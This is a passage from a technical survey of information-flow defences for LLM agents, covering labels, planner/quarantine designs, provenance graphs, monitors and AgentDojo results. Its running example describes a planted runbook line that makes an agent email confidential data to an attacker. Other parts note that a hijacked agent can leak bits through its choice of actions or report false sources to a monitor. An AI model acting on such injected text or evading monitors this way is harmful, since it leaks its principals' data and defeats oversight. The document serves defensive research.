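Other tasks require the planning model to learn something from the untrusted text. It can't decide whether to create a calendar event, for example, without knowing whether any email asks for a meeting. FIDES lets the planning model ask the isolated model a question and specify the type of answer. The software then forces the answer into that type, and FIDES adds the type to the label. The types form a lattice of their own, ordered by how much information they can carry:

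$$\text{yes/no} \sqsubseteq \text{choice from a list} \sqsubseteq \text{free text}$$

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among three options carries about 1.6 bits, while free text can carry malicious instructions. An operator can therefore write a policy that accepts an untrusted yes or no but refuses untrusted text. Accepting untrusted data under such a policy is called endorsement, the integrity counterpart of declassification.

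Costa and colleagues argue that a yes or no on its own is unlikely to deliver a prompt injection. That seems right, but the answer can still be false. Anyone who can email the user can cause a "yes" by asking for a meeting. The limit also applies to each answer separately, so twenty yes-or-no questions can let through twenty bits. The version of FIDES they tested did not include restricted answer types, because most tasks in their benchmark did not need them.

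With the wiki labelled untrusted, FIDES would hide the runbook from the vendor-review agent's planning model. The planning model could have the isolated model search a list of files on the drive for the documents that the checklist names. The isolated model could then write the summary, and the planning model could send the resulting variable to the reviewers, assuming their address is in the operator's instructions. The planning model would never read the planted line, so the line would not prompt it to send a second email.

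The agent might instead ask the isolated model who should receive the report. The attacker's address would then come back in a variable labelled untrusted, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient would stop the email. The trust check in Costa and colleagues' tests covered only whether the model had chosen the call in a trusted context, not the labels on the call's arguments. Combined with the either-is-enough rule, that check would let this email through.

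### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps all tool results from the planning model. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a privileged model that turns the user's request into code without seeing any of the values the code will later handle, and a quarantined model that interprets untrusted text while the code runs but can't change the code. The user's request therefore determines which steps run and in what order (the control flow), while untrusted content can affect only the values that pass between steps (the data flow).

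*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same approach as an agent that writes a formal program, with calls to unprivileged models wherever the program must process untrusted text. For the vendor review, such a program might look like this:

```
runbook = read_runbook()
ids     = quarantined("Which documents does this list?", runbook)
docs    = [read_document(i) for i in ids]
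summary = quarantined("Summarise, following the checklist", runbook, docs)
send_report(REVIEWERS, "Vendor review", summary)
```

The planted line is inside `runbook`. It can distort the summary or change which documents the program opens, but it can't add a second call to `send_report`.

A fixed program can still handle a value that an attacker chose. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice on which an attacker has put their own account number. The agent pays the attacker even though every step of its plan is correct and the invoice contains no hidden instruction. CaMeL therefore attaches "capabilities" to each value, which record where the value came from and who may receive it. Each tool has a policy that checks these capabilities. The policy for `send_report` could require the recipient's address to come from the user or the operator.

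Such policies can express conditions that comparing labels cannot. Girrens and Wang object that security then depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool, whereas a lattice applies one rule everywhere.

The larger difficulty for the vendor-review agent is that its runbook is supposed to determine the steps. If the procurement team adds a step that needs another tool, CaMeL's privileged model will write its program without that step. FIDES is more flexible because its planning model keeps making decisions during the run and can use any result that doesn't raise the history's label. But when an agent takes its orders from a document many people can edit, its work is hard to separate from the attack, and neither design removes that problem.

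Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, also writes the whole plan first, and extends the protection across several requests. In their example, the agent stores a poisoned invoice on Monday, and the user asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday. SPA stores the invoice with its untrusted label and shows the planner only a description of it on Tuesday. *Flowsh* (2026), which covers agents that run shell commands, labels the files themselves, so a command that opens a file in a later session picks up the file's label. Flowsh joins the labels of all a command's inputs into the labels of all its outputs, even when an input had no effect, so it too is prone to label creep.

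### Explicit secrecy and non-interference

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. Denning distinguished explicit flows, in which a program transfers data, from implicit flows, in which a secret determines whether the program does something others can observe.

Suppose the vendor-review agent also has a tool called `request_callback`, which takes no arguments and notifies a vendor that the company wants to talk. If the agent uses it only when a confidential document recommends renewing the contract, the vendor learns the recommendation. The call contains no text from the document and has no arguments for the reader check to examine.

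Costa and colleagues show that their label-tracking loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out explicit flows of secrets and permits implicit ones. To define it, take the sequence of steps that the agent actually carried out and call its combined effect on stored data $g$. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two possible states of the data that have the same public contents but may have different secrets, written $d_1 =_L d_2$. Explicit secrecy requires that

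$$d_1 =_L d_2 \ \Rightarrow\ g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

In other words, if the same steps had run on different secrets, an outsider would have seen the same things. The `request_callback` example satisfies this definition because the notification is identical whatever the document contains. The definition doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from which steps the agent took.

Non-interference is a stronger property that covers both kinds of flow, requiring that outsiders see the same thing whatever the secrets are, even when the secrets change the agent's decisions. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after one that may read a secret. They chose explicit secrecy as a practical compromise, as did TaintDroid (an earlier system for tracking data on smartphones) and some web browsers. Their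 proof treats the model as a deterministic function and doesn't cover side channels such as the timing of network traffic.

The case for ignoring implicit flows is persuasive for an agent that must read confidential documents and email people about them, but an attacker may be able to use those flows to leak data efficiently. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a small programming language for agents, argues that a guarantee that ignores control flow is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. For instance, a hijacked agent that can choose among 16 harmless-looking public actions could reveal four bits with each choice. *The LLMbda Calculus* therefore aims for a form of non-interference. The guarantee is probabilistic, because a model can respond differently to the same input, and it doesn't cover what an outsider learns from whether the program finishes.

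SPA also tracks control flow. If a condition depends on untrusted data, the steps that follow from it inherit the untrusted label. When Girrens and Wang switched on SPA's label checks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. They attribute most of the drop to plans that passed untrusted tool results to actions requiring trusted input, so it does not measure the effect of control-flow tracking alone.

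### Dropping labels that did not matter

Another way to reduce label creep is to find out which inputs the model needed. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how many people live in New York City. The agent's search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives about 8 million, and the model answers 8.4 million. Under the usual rule the answer is untrusted, although the trusted page alone would have been enough.

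Their method first runs the model on everything and records the answer $y$. It then considers a less restrictive label $L'$ and removes every document whose label is not at or below it. The method measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer with only the remaining documents, $C_{|L'}$, in place of the full set $C$. It accepts the less restrictive label if

$$U(y \mid C) - U(y \mid C_{|L'}) \leq \lambda$$

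Here $U$ increases with the probability the model assigns to the answer, and $\lambda$ is the loss the operator will tolerate. The method then reruns the model on the reduced set and returns the new answer instead of the old one.

The second run makes the method safe because the new answer comes from a model that never received the removed documents. The measurement can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to mislead it, but a bad measurement makes the answer worse without making the text's label wrong. A small implicit flow remains, since the removed documents influenced the first answer and therefore the decision to remove them.

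For the vendor-review agent, the method would test whether the model could have produced the attacker's address without the runbook. It almost certainly could not, so the call would remain untrusted. If the measurement wrongly showed that it could, the model would have no planted line to follow in the second run.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. In one test, each question came with 14 documents containing invented personal data, giving 16,384 possible subsets. The method found exactly the right labels for 86% of questions, while asking the larger Llama 2 model which documents it had used worked for only 13%. The method did worse on news articles. Among questions where a better label was possible, it found that label for 57% with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one, even when the agent had all the relevant articles. The researchers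 mostly measured these rates on prepared answers, so the rates reflect how well the method finds labels more than how well it works in a running agent.

The number of extra runs depends on the number of labels. The method needs one comparison and one new answer if the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", but if each document has its own label, the number of extra runs can grow exponentially in the worst case.

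Other methods estimate influence without replacing the answer. *GIF* (2026) measures how much information about a slight change to the model's internal representation of one passage would reach the output. An operator can set a threshold below which this flow is ignored. But *Sightline* (2026) warns that an input the model attends to only faintly can still decide the output. Any method that drops labels from an existing answer may therefore miss a real flow, and *Sightline* argues that such a method is reliable only if its miss rate is also reported. Joining all the labels never misses a flow but causes label creep.

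### Provenance graphs

A joined label shows that something untrusted influenced an email, but not which page. A provenance graph keeps the individual links. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines one for agents. Its nodes are pieces of information, such as documents and tool results, and events, such as tool calls, and its links record how these relate. The paper also separates influence from support, because a tool result can affect a decision without justifying it. The planted line caused the agent to send the email, but it wasn't evidence that the company wanted an outside archive to have a copy.

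Agent-Sentry builds such a graph for each run and uses it to block actions. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, make the user's request and each tool call a node. Every argument of a call has links back to the nodes that supplied it. The graph also records whether the model copied the value word for word, derived it from the source, or generated it. For the attacker's email, it would contain something like this:

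| Argument of `send_report` | Source | How the model obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | `read_runbook` | Copied |
| Body | Both `read_document` calls | Derived |

This comes much closer to explaining the leak than a single label would. The weakness is that the agent reports the sources itself, so a hijacked model could report false ones. Agent-Sentry collects these reports by adding instructions to the system prompt and extra fields to each tool, and it removes the fields before the tool runs. To catch false reports, it also searches earlier untrusted results for the exact value of each argument. This search would expose a false claim that the attacker's address came from the user, but it would miss pricing terms that the model had paraphrased.

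Agent-Sentry also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value. For an argument with a set of sources $s$, the count is

$$\text{depth}(s) = \max_{c \in s} \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \text{ is not an untrusted retrieval} \\ 1 + \max_{a} \text{depth}(s_a) & \text{if it is} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ ranges over the arguments of $c$, and $s_a$ is the set of sources for each one. If an untrusted web page supplies a link and the agent copies text from the page behind it, that text has a depth of 2. Sequeira and colleagues treat a depth of two or more as the mark of a laundered injection, which passes through several untrusted sources before it reaches an action.

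In the vendor review, the attacker's address has a depth of only 1, because it came straight from the runbook. The body has a depth of 0 if the operator counts the internal drive as trusted. If the operator counts the drive as untrusted and the agent got the document names from the runbook, the body has a depth of 2, and the body of a legitimate report would have the same depth. The count alone would be misleading here, but Agent-Sentry uses it as one of 17 features in a classifier that compares each action with earlier legitimate and malicious runs.

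The classifier allows the action, blocks it, or passes it on as ambiguous. Agent-Sentry then checks ambiguous actions against a list of values from earlier legitimate runs, such as known recipients. If an action is still ambiguous, a language model judges whether it fits the user's request. In tests on 5,380 recorded runs, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of the attacks and allowed 96.4% of the legitimate runs, and the language model had to judge only 3.1% of actions. A language model generated many of the legitimate requests, so real users' requests may be less regular.

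Agent-Sentry doesn't require operators to write label policies, but it offers no guarantee like explicit secrecy. Someone must also still classify each retrieval tool as trusted or untrusted. If the classifier classified the email to the attacker as ambiguous, the list of known recipients would not clear it, because the address is new and came from an untrusted page. The decision would then go to the judge, which checks for commands where content is normally descriptive. A runbook consists of commands, so the planted line would look normal there. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

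## What does each method remember, and what does it discard?

Scores, labels and provenance graphs all summarise what an agent has done. If two sessions have the same summary, the defence has to make the same decision about the next email in both. One way to find what a summary leaves out is to look for two sessions that have the same summary but need different decisions.

### Two pairs of sessions

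Sinha and Zaharia set the vendor-review agent's score to rise by 30 points for each `read_document` call, with a threshold of 50. In one session, the agent might open two brochures that the vendors give to anyone who asks. In another, it might open two confidential price lists, one from each vendor. If it then tries to email a summary outside the company in either session, the score is 60 and the policy denies the email. The labels differ, because anyone may read the brochures but only procurement staff may read a summary of both price lists.

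Suppose another agent sends customer records to an outside support firm. The firm's staff may read any customer's record, since they don't know who will call next. In one session, the agent sends them one record so that they can handle a complaint. In another, it sends them 10,000. All the records have the same "confidential" label and the same permitted readers, so a label check gives the same result for both sessions. A limit of 500 records a day would allow the first transfer but not the second.

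| Session | Sum | Who may read the data | Decision by sum | Decision by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two public brochures | 60 points | Anyone | Deny | Allow |
| Two confidential price lists | 60 points | Procurement | Deny | Deny |
| One customer record | 1 record | Company and support firm | Allow | Allow |
| 10,000 customer records | 10,000 records | Company and support firm | Deny | Allow |

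An operator could fix the score by giving public brochures no points, but the score would then depend on a label that somebody had already given each document. This also fixes only the brochure case. Two price lists from vendor A would still score 60, the same as one from A and one from B, although A may receive a summary of its own prices but not of B's.

The record limit also has a weakness, because it depends on what the policy counts. Omnigent's score adds points for each call, so a query that returns 10,000 rows would add no more than a query that returns one. The policy can apply the 500-record limit only if the tool reports how many records it returned.

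### Adding and joining

The two pairs behave differently because of a basic difference between addition and the join from Denning's lattice:

$$w + w = 2w \qquad\qquad L \sqcup L = L$$

Joining a label with itself leaves it unchanged, whereas adding the same nonzero number to a total a second time changes the total again. Mathematicians call an operation like the join idempotent. A join gives the least restrictive label that both inputs can flow into, so if both inputs have the label $L$, the result is $L$. Similarly, the intersection of a set of readers with itself is the same set. The ten-thousandth customer record with the same label therefore doesn't change the label of the email.

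For confidentiality, this is usually what an operator wants, because a second copy of a secret is no more sensitive than the first. A risk score wrongly counts both copies. If the vendor-review agent opens the same price list twice, perhaps because it lost its place, the score reaches 60 even though the agent learned nothing new from the second read.

Neither operation depends on the order of reads. Reading a brochure and then a price list gives the same total and the same label as reading them in reverse. But it does matter whether a read comes before or after an attempt to send data, because both methods check the total or label when the agent tries to send.

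This also explains two results from earlier systems. FinHarness takes the maximum of its risk signals, and a maximum is a join on numbers. Its numeric session total therefore behaves like a label, and repeating a weak signal doesn't raise it. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues define a yes-or-no answer type. Joining two of these types gives the same type, so twenty yes-or-no answers get the same label as one.

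A label could record quantity if it were detailed enough. Suppose each customer record's label contained that record's ID number, and joining two labels combined their lists of numbers. The email's label would then list 10,000 numbers, and a policy could count them. But this label grows with the data, so it needs much more storage and processing than a simple label.

### What each record keeps

The table compares the plainest version of each method.

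| | Running score | Label | Provenance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the data | Lost | Kept as a category or a set of readers | Kept for each item |
| Quantity | Kept, in units the operator chose | Lost | Kept if the graph stores sizes |
| Order | Lost | Lost | Kept between linked events, and between others if the graph numbers them |
| Time | Lost, unless points expire | Lost | Kept if the graph stores times |
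| Recipient | Lost | Permitted readers kept, actual recipients lost | Kept |
| Cause | Lost | Only whether untrusted data may have had an influence | Links to the possible inputs |
| Storage | One number per session | One label per item tracked | Grows with every event |

Some policies are hard to write even with a graph. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), adds each event in a session to a graph and checks it with logical rules. These rules work on facts that are either true or false, and they have no built-in support for time. Anyone who wants a rate limit has to do the timestamp bookkeeping by hand, whereas Dogwood has an operator for rate limits.

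Other systems store the history as a list. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy as a pattern of permitted sequences, and it allows a tool call only if the session so far, plus that call, could be the start of a permitted sequence. It therefore preserves the order of events, and it can carry values from one step to a later one. *LEANGUARD* (2026) evaluates conditions such as "this happened within the window" by searching backwards through the list of events. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) stores the event history alongside named facts, such as a document's source, and counters for quantities such as tokens used. A monitor that stored the history, facts and counters would distinguish both pairs of sessions, provided its facts included the documents' classifications.

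A monitor may need very little storage to enforce a fixed policy. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), which concerns monitors that run inside an operating system's kernel, proves that the monitor's size grows in proportion to the length of the policy and the number of past conditions the policy declares, but not with the length of the session.

A graph has no such limit. In the Agent-Sentry graph that Sequeira and colleagues define, a session with $n$ tool calls has $n+1$ nodes, counting the user's request. If every call has $k$ arguments and each one links back to everything before it, the number of links is

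$$k \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

A session of 100 calls with three arguments each would have 101 nodes and at most 15,150 links. Real sessions should have far fewer links, since most arguments come from one or two places. Even the maximum is small for a computer, although the documents and messages the nodes refer to would take up much more space.

The benefit of the extra detail is clearest when a correct label isn't enough to identify the right value. *Trident* (2026) includes an instruction to use the chosen supplier's usual account from the user's transaction history. That history may contain dozens of account numbers, all trusted, but only one is right. *Trident* points out that an integrity label alone doesn't establish where a value came from, and that a claim about its source by the model that handled the data isn't evidence either. Its monitor therefore keeps its own record of the values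 it has bound.

### Two flags for a whole session

Some of Omnigent's policies fall between a score and a full set of labels. Sinha and colleagues' policy for Willison's three conditions stores two flags for the session. One switches on when the agent reads private data, the other when it reads untrusted content, and each stays on once set. The policy denies an outgoing call only when both flags are on.

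In one test, a customer ticket told a support agent to copy revenue figures from an internal document to an outside mailbox. Without the policy, the agent sent the figures. With it, reading the ticket and the document set both flags, so the policy denied the email. When another customer asked for a password-reset link, the agent never opened private data, so the policy allowed its reply. With the vendor-review settings, Omnigent's score would have missed the attack, because reading one internal document would add only 30 points.

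The two flags amount to a single label on the whole session. Write $p$ for the private-data flag and $u$ for the untrusted-content flag. After an event $e$, the policy computes

$$(p', u') = (p \lor p_e,\ u \lor u_e)$$

where $p_e$ and $u_e$ are 1 if the event brings in that kind of content and 0 if it doesn't. The "or" is the join of a two-value lattice, so the pair of flags is a join of confidentiality and integrity labels. It is the same label that the basic version of FIDES keeps for the agent's history, before FIDES starts hiding results in variables.

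The rules differ in their decisions. The table shows what each one does with an email to someone outside the company who isn't entitled to the private data.

| What the agent has read | Three-condition policy | Trust check | Reader check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Private data only | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Untrusted content only | Allow | Deny | Allow |
| Both | Deny | Deny | Deny |

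For these emails, the three-condition policy gives the same results as the either-is-enough rule that Costa and colleagues tested. But their reader check depends on the recipient. The two flags don't record who may read the data, so once both are on, the policy also denies an email to a colleague who is entitled to everything in it. An operator could exempt some addresses, since an Omnigent policy can inspect the details of a call, but that would mean adding a list of readers by hand.

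The policy produces no false positives on tickets that need no private data, such as the password-reset test that Sinha and colleagues present under the heading "No false positives". But if a customer asks about a disputed charge and the agent looks it up in a private billing system, both flags are on and the policy blocks a legitimate reply.

The policy handles the earlier pairs as a label would. It can separate the brochures from the price lists if the operator defines "private" by document and not just by tool, and if the runbook counts as untrusted. It can't separate one customer record from 10,000, because a flag that is already on can't record anything more.

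### Labels on files

Omnigent's Google Drive policy, as Zaharia and colleagues describe it, stores a little more. It lets an agent write only to documents that the agent created in the current session, so it has to keep a list of them. The operator can also mark documents as confidential. Once the agent opens one, the policy allows writes only to that confidential set. The agent can no longer write to a document it created earlier, because it might copy confidential text into it, where someone without clearance could read it. This is the "no write-down" rule of the Bell-LaPadula model, a classic scheme for protecting classified files.

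The policy stores a list of the documents the agent created and one label for the session. It does not need to record which confidential document the agent opened, or how much of it the agent read.

Blocking the write is necessary because the new document isn't in the confidential set. A system that labels each file can allow the write and relabel the file. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that run terminal commands. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, observes which files and network addresses the command touches, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. It stores one label for the agent's working memory and one for each file.

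In their example, `servers.csv` is a sensitive company inventory and `report.txt` is a harmless status report.

| Command | Label on `report.txt` afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` to an outside site | Public | Allow |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload `report.txt` to the same site | Sensitive | Deny |

The agent runs the same upload command twice, and one upload is allowed while the other is blocked. It can still upload another status file afterwards, because the copy moved the inventory between files without bringing it into the model's context. A session-wide flag set at the copy would have blocked that upload too.

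A rule that searches past events could also catch the second upload, by checking whether the agent had copied `servers.csv` to the file it was about to send. But if the agent copied `servers.csv` to a temporary file and then copied that file to `report.txt`, the rule would need to cover two steps, and the agent could always add a third. Sistla and colleagues make this objection to monitors that keep a history of events without labels, including AWS's. With labels, each copy carries forward the labels from earlier copies, so one rule covers any number of steps.

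However, the label doesn't record the route the data took. After the denial, it shows that `report.txt` is sensitive, but not that its contents came from `servers.csv`. Tether's labels also don't record failed attempts. Sistla and colleagues prove that a denied action leaves the security state unchanged, so an unauthorised attempt can't alter any labels. This also means that an agent that has just tried ten forbidden uploads has the same state as one that has tried none. ClawSentry would treat the two differently, because it records refusals and compares later calls with them.

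### Computing a summary from the full record

Database researchers have worked out precisely how different summaries relate to a full record. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) give each row of a database its own variable and write a polynomial for each query result. Multiplying variables means the query used those rows together, and adding terms means it could reach the result in more than one way.

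One of their queries runs on a table with rows $p$, $r$ and $s$. Two of its results are:

| Result | Polynomial | Rows involved | Copies of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(d,e)$ | $2r^2 + rs$ | $r$ and $s$ | 55 |
| $(f,e)$ | $2s^2 + rs$ | $r$ and $s$ | 7 |

The polynomial $2r^2 + rs$ means the query reaches the result in three ways. Two of them use row $r$ twice, and the third uses $r$ and $s$ together. The values in the last column are for a table with five copies of $r$ and one of $s$. This gives $2 \times 25 + 5 = 55$ for the first polynomial and $2 \times 1 + 5 = 7$ for the second.

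Both results have the same list of sources, so nobody could work out these counts from the list. Nor does the list show what happens if row $s$ turns out to be false. Setting $s$ to zero leaves $2r^2$ in the first polynomial and nothing in the second, so only the first result still holds without $s$. A label computed from the list of sources contains even less information than the list.

Green and colleagues prove that the polynomial is enough to recover the other summaries. A commutative semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual rules of arithmetic, though subtraction and division may be impossible. Counts form one, and so do true-or-false values. For any commutative semiring $K$ and any choice $v$ of a value for each row, there is exactly one consistent way to evaluate every polynomial:

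$$\text{Eval}_v : \mathbb{N}[X] \to K$$

Here $\mathbb{N}[X]$ is the set of polynomials in the row variables with whole-number coefficients. Assigning values to the variables and evaluating a result's polynomial gives the same answer as attaching those values to the rows and running the query. Someone who has kept the polynomials can therefore answer a new question later without running the query again.

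The same idea applies to the vendor-review agent's summary. Write $c$ for the checklist and $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the two price lists. The agent used all three together, so the summary's provenance is $c\,d_1 d_2$. To get risk points, replace multiplication with addition. To get permitted readers, replace it with intersection:

$$0 + 30 + 30 = 60$$

$$\text{everyone} \cap \{\text{procurement}, A\} \cap \{\text{procurement}, B\} = \{\text{procurement}\}$$

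Neither answer is enough to reconstruct $c\,d_1 d_2$. An agent that read one price list twice would also have 60 points, and an agent that read 50 documents might also have a summary that only procurement may see. The points and the permitted readers also can't be worked out from each other.

Recomputing a session score also requires a record of every event in the session, because the score counts events that contributed nothing to the outgoing message. Suppose the agent finishes its review and the user then asks it to email the building's visitor rules to a caterer. Neither price list contributed to that email, so its polynomial contains only the visitor rules and evaluates to zero points. The session score is still 60, so the policy denies the email.

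Counting unrelated events causes false blocks like this one, but is sometimes justified. A refused upload is a reason to check the next email more closely, even though it supplies no text to that email. The basic version of FIDES can also block the caterer's email, because of label creep.

The main difficulty in applying this theory to agents is that a language model provides no formula for how it combined its inputs. A database query provides that formula, so the software can write down the polynomial exactly. Treating the model's output as a product of everything it read is safe for labels but makes the record much less informative.

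Recording full provenance also slows the database down, so *Data Flow Control* (2026) proposes rewriting each query to compute only what a data policy needs. The paper uses provenance polynomials to express these policies for agents. A policy can add up values to limit a total, or collect them in a set to count the distinct ones. Computing only what the policy needs is sensible for blocking, where the operator has chosen the policy in advance, but less so for investigation, because an investigator usually doesn't know the question until after the leak.

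### What a monitor can enforce from one run

A larger record of a session lets an operator enforce more policies, but even a complete record isn't enough to enforce some policies. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which policies a monitor can enforce by following a program step by step and stopping it just before a violation. He models the monitor as a security automaton, which has a set of states and rules for moving between them. If the automaton has no move for the program's next step, the monitor stops the program.

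His simplest example forbids sending a message after reading a file. The automaton needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first to the second, where sending is not allowed. Omnigent's private-data flag, taken alone, works the same way but leads to a less strict decision. A running score and a set of labels also fit the model, with the score needing one state for each possible total.

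Schneider shows that such a monitor can only enforce what computer scientists call safety properties. For a policy to qualify, it must meet three conditions:

- It judges each run on its own, without comparing it to other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Any violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

"The agent never emails a price list to an outsider" qualifies. "The reviewers eventually get their report" does not, because an unfinished run might still deliver it. "The reviewers get their report within an hour" does qualify, since the violation is definite once the hour is up. (The monitor can detect that the hour has passed, but it can't make the agent finish in time, and Schneider notes that not every safety property is enforceable.)

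Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studies monitors that store only the set of actions they have allowed so far, without their order. This shallow history is enough to enforce several well-known policies, including the Chinese Wall policy, under which a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open a competitor's. It is also enough for the low-water-mark policy, under which reading a less trustworthy file lowers the reader's own trust level. The integrity label on an agent's history works in essentially the same way as the low-water-mark policy.

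A shallow history records which events have happened but not their order, so it fails when order matters. Suppose a manager has to approve each report after the agent's last edit. The agent should be allowed to send the report if it edits and then gets approval, but not if it gets approval and then edits. Both sequences leave the same set, {edit, approval}, so the monitor has to treat them alike. Using one flag for edits and another for approval has the same problem if the flags never switch off.

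The remedy is to let the monitor remove events from its set. If each edit erases the earlier approval, the set is {edit, approval} when the approval came last and {edit} when the edit did. Fong proves that with a suitable removal rule, a monitor can enforce policies that it cannot enforce if it keeps every event, although no such rule covers every policy. AWS's private-banking example does something similar by requiring an approval with no completed trade since.

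Fong then generalises from sets to any summary $\alpha$ of the history. He requires that if two histories have the same summary, they still have the same summary after the same next action:

$$\alpha(h) = \alpha(h') \ \Rightarrow\ \alpha(ha) = \alpha(h'a)$$

Running totals and session labels both meet this condition. Fong proves that if one summary distinguishes everything that another does and more, it can enforce strictly more policies. He also finds pairs of summaries that can't be ranked, because each distinguishes histories that the other merges. The two pairs of sessions show that scores and labels can't be ranked either. Storing both would distinguish the sessions in each pair.

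These comparisons depend on what the monitor records about each action. Fong notes that if each action is recorded with its position in the sequence, the set alone is enough to reconstruct the order. Likewise, a total of records is useful only if the tool reports how many it returned, and a label only if somebody has classified the document.

### Policies that compare several runs

Non-interference fails Schneider's first condition because it compares what outsiders see under different secrets, and a single run contains only one set of secrets. For example, suppose the agent with the `request_callback` tool, which notifies a vendor that the company wants to talk, reads a confidential recommendation and then requests a callback. The vendor learns that the recommendation was positive if the agent would have stayed silent after a negative one, but learns nothing about it if the agent would have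 requested the callback regardless. The log and the provenance graph are the same in both cases.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such requirements hyperproperties, because they apply to the set of all runs a system could produce. Their version of non-interference, for a system that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, can be written as

$$\forall t \in T\ \ \exists t' \in T:\ \ \text{secret}(t') = \varnothing \ \text{ and }\ \text{public}(t') = \text{public}(t)$$

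Here $T$ is the set of possible runs. For every run $t$, there must be another run $t'$ that has no secret inputs but looks the same to an outsider. By contrast, "no network write after a file read" is an ordinary property, because one log is enough to check it.

A monitor that follows one run can still prevent these leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on publicly visible actions. Costa and colleagues avoided that ban by settling for explicit secrecy. Schneider points out that monitors that claim to prevent information flow enforce stricter rules like this, and as a result they also stop harmless runs.

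Blocking can even create a leak of this kind. Stopping more runs never breaks a safety property, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can break non-interference. In their example, a program may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, and nothing specifies which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Removing the first two options makes the program always output the secret. Similarly, suppose the vendor-review agent sends every vendor a routine notice when a review is finished. If a defence blocks the notice only when the agent has read a confidential document, a vendor expecting the notice can infer from its absence that the company has such a document.

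## In tests, how many attacks does each method stop, and how much work does it block?

A defence can stop every leak by blocking every outgoing message, so a useful test measures both the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in which the attacker gets what they wanted, and how much legitimate work still gets done. For the second, most studies report the share of tasks the agent completes. This differs from the false-block rate because even an undefended agent fails some tasks when the model makes a mistake.

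### FIDES and CaMeL on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. They paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting and used an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. They ran most tests on GPT-4o and repeated some on o1, an early reasoning model. The results are from 2025, and both models are now well out of date.

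Without a defence, 152 injections succeeded. With policy checks on, none succeeded against FIDES or against a basic agent that tracks labels but doesn't hide results in variables. With the checks off, only 21 succeeded against FIDES, because most of the hostile text never reached its planning model.

The zero depends on how the researchers labelled the data. AgentDojo comes without labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This guaranteed that the labels were right for every attack. A company that wrongly labels its wiki as trusted, as in the vendor-review example, could do much worse.

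The figure of zero successful attacks against FIDES also depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes, which the researchers ruled out by hand. Across all the agents they tested, the disputed cases included calls that the policy engine had blocked and actions that the policy permits, such as a Slack message with no link or confidential content. Ruling these out is reasonable, but an attacker could still get the agent to post a harmless message.

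Since both labelled agents stopped every attack, they differ only in how much work they allow. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on GPT-4o with no attack under way. The last column shows the percentage of tasks that a fixed sequence of tool calls can solve, regardless of the data.

| Setting | Undefended | Basic labelled agent | FIDES | Solvable with a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
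| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 95.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 90.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 57.1 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 74.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic labelled agent, meaning 8 percentage points (50.0% against 41.9%). The gap rises to 16 points with o1. But FIDES's completion rate was 34 points lower than the undefended agent's.

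The last column helps to explain the loss. Under the policies in this test, FIDES should ideally complete every task that a fixed plan can solve. In banking it came within four points of that level, so a better model could improve the result only slightly unless the policies changed. In travel it completed less than half of the tasks it could have, mostly because GPT-4o was bad at using variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

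With its policy checks switched off, FIDES completed 23.7 points fewer tasks than an undefended agent on GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points fewer on o1. These differences measure the effect of hiding data by itself. The researchers quote the o1 figure in their summary, but it understates how much work FIDES would block in real use, when its policies are enforced.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported a smaller loss for CaMeL, which sets its whole plan before reading any data. In their 2025 tests, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. These results don't show that CaMeL is better than FIDES, because the two were tested with different models and policies. Girrens and Wang's SPA, another system that plans first, lost 24 points on the same benchmark.

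### Leaks through ordinary requests

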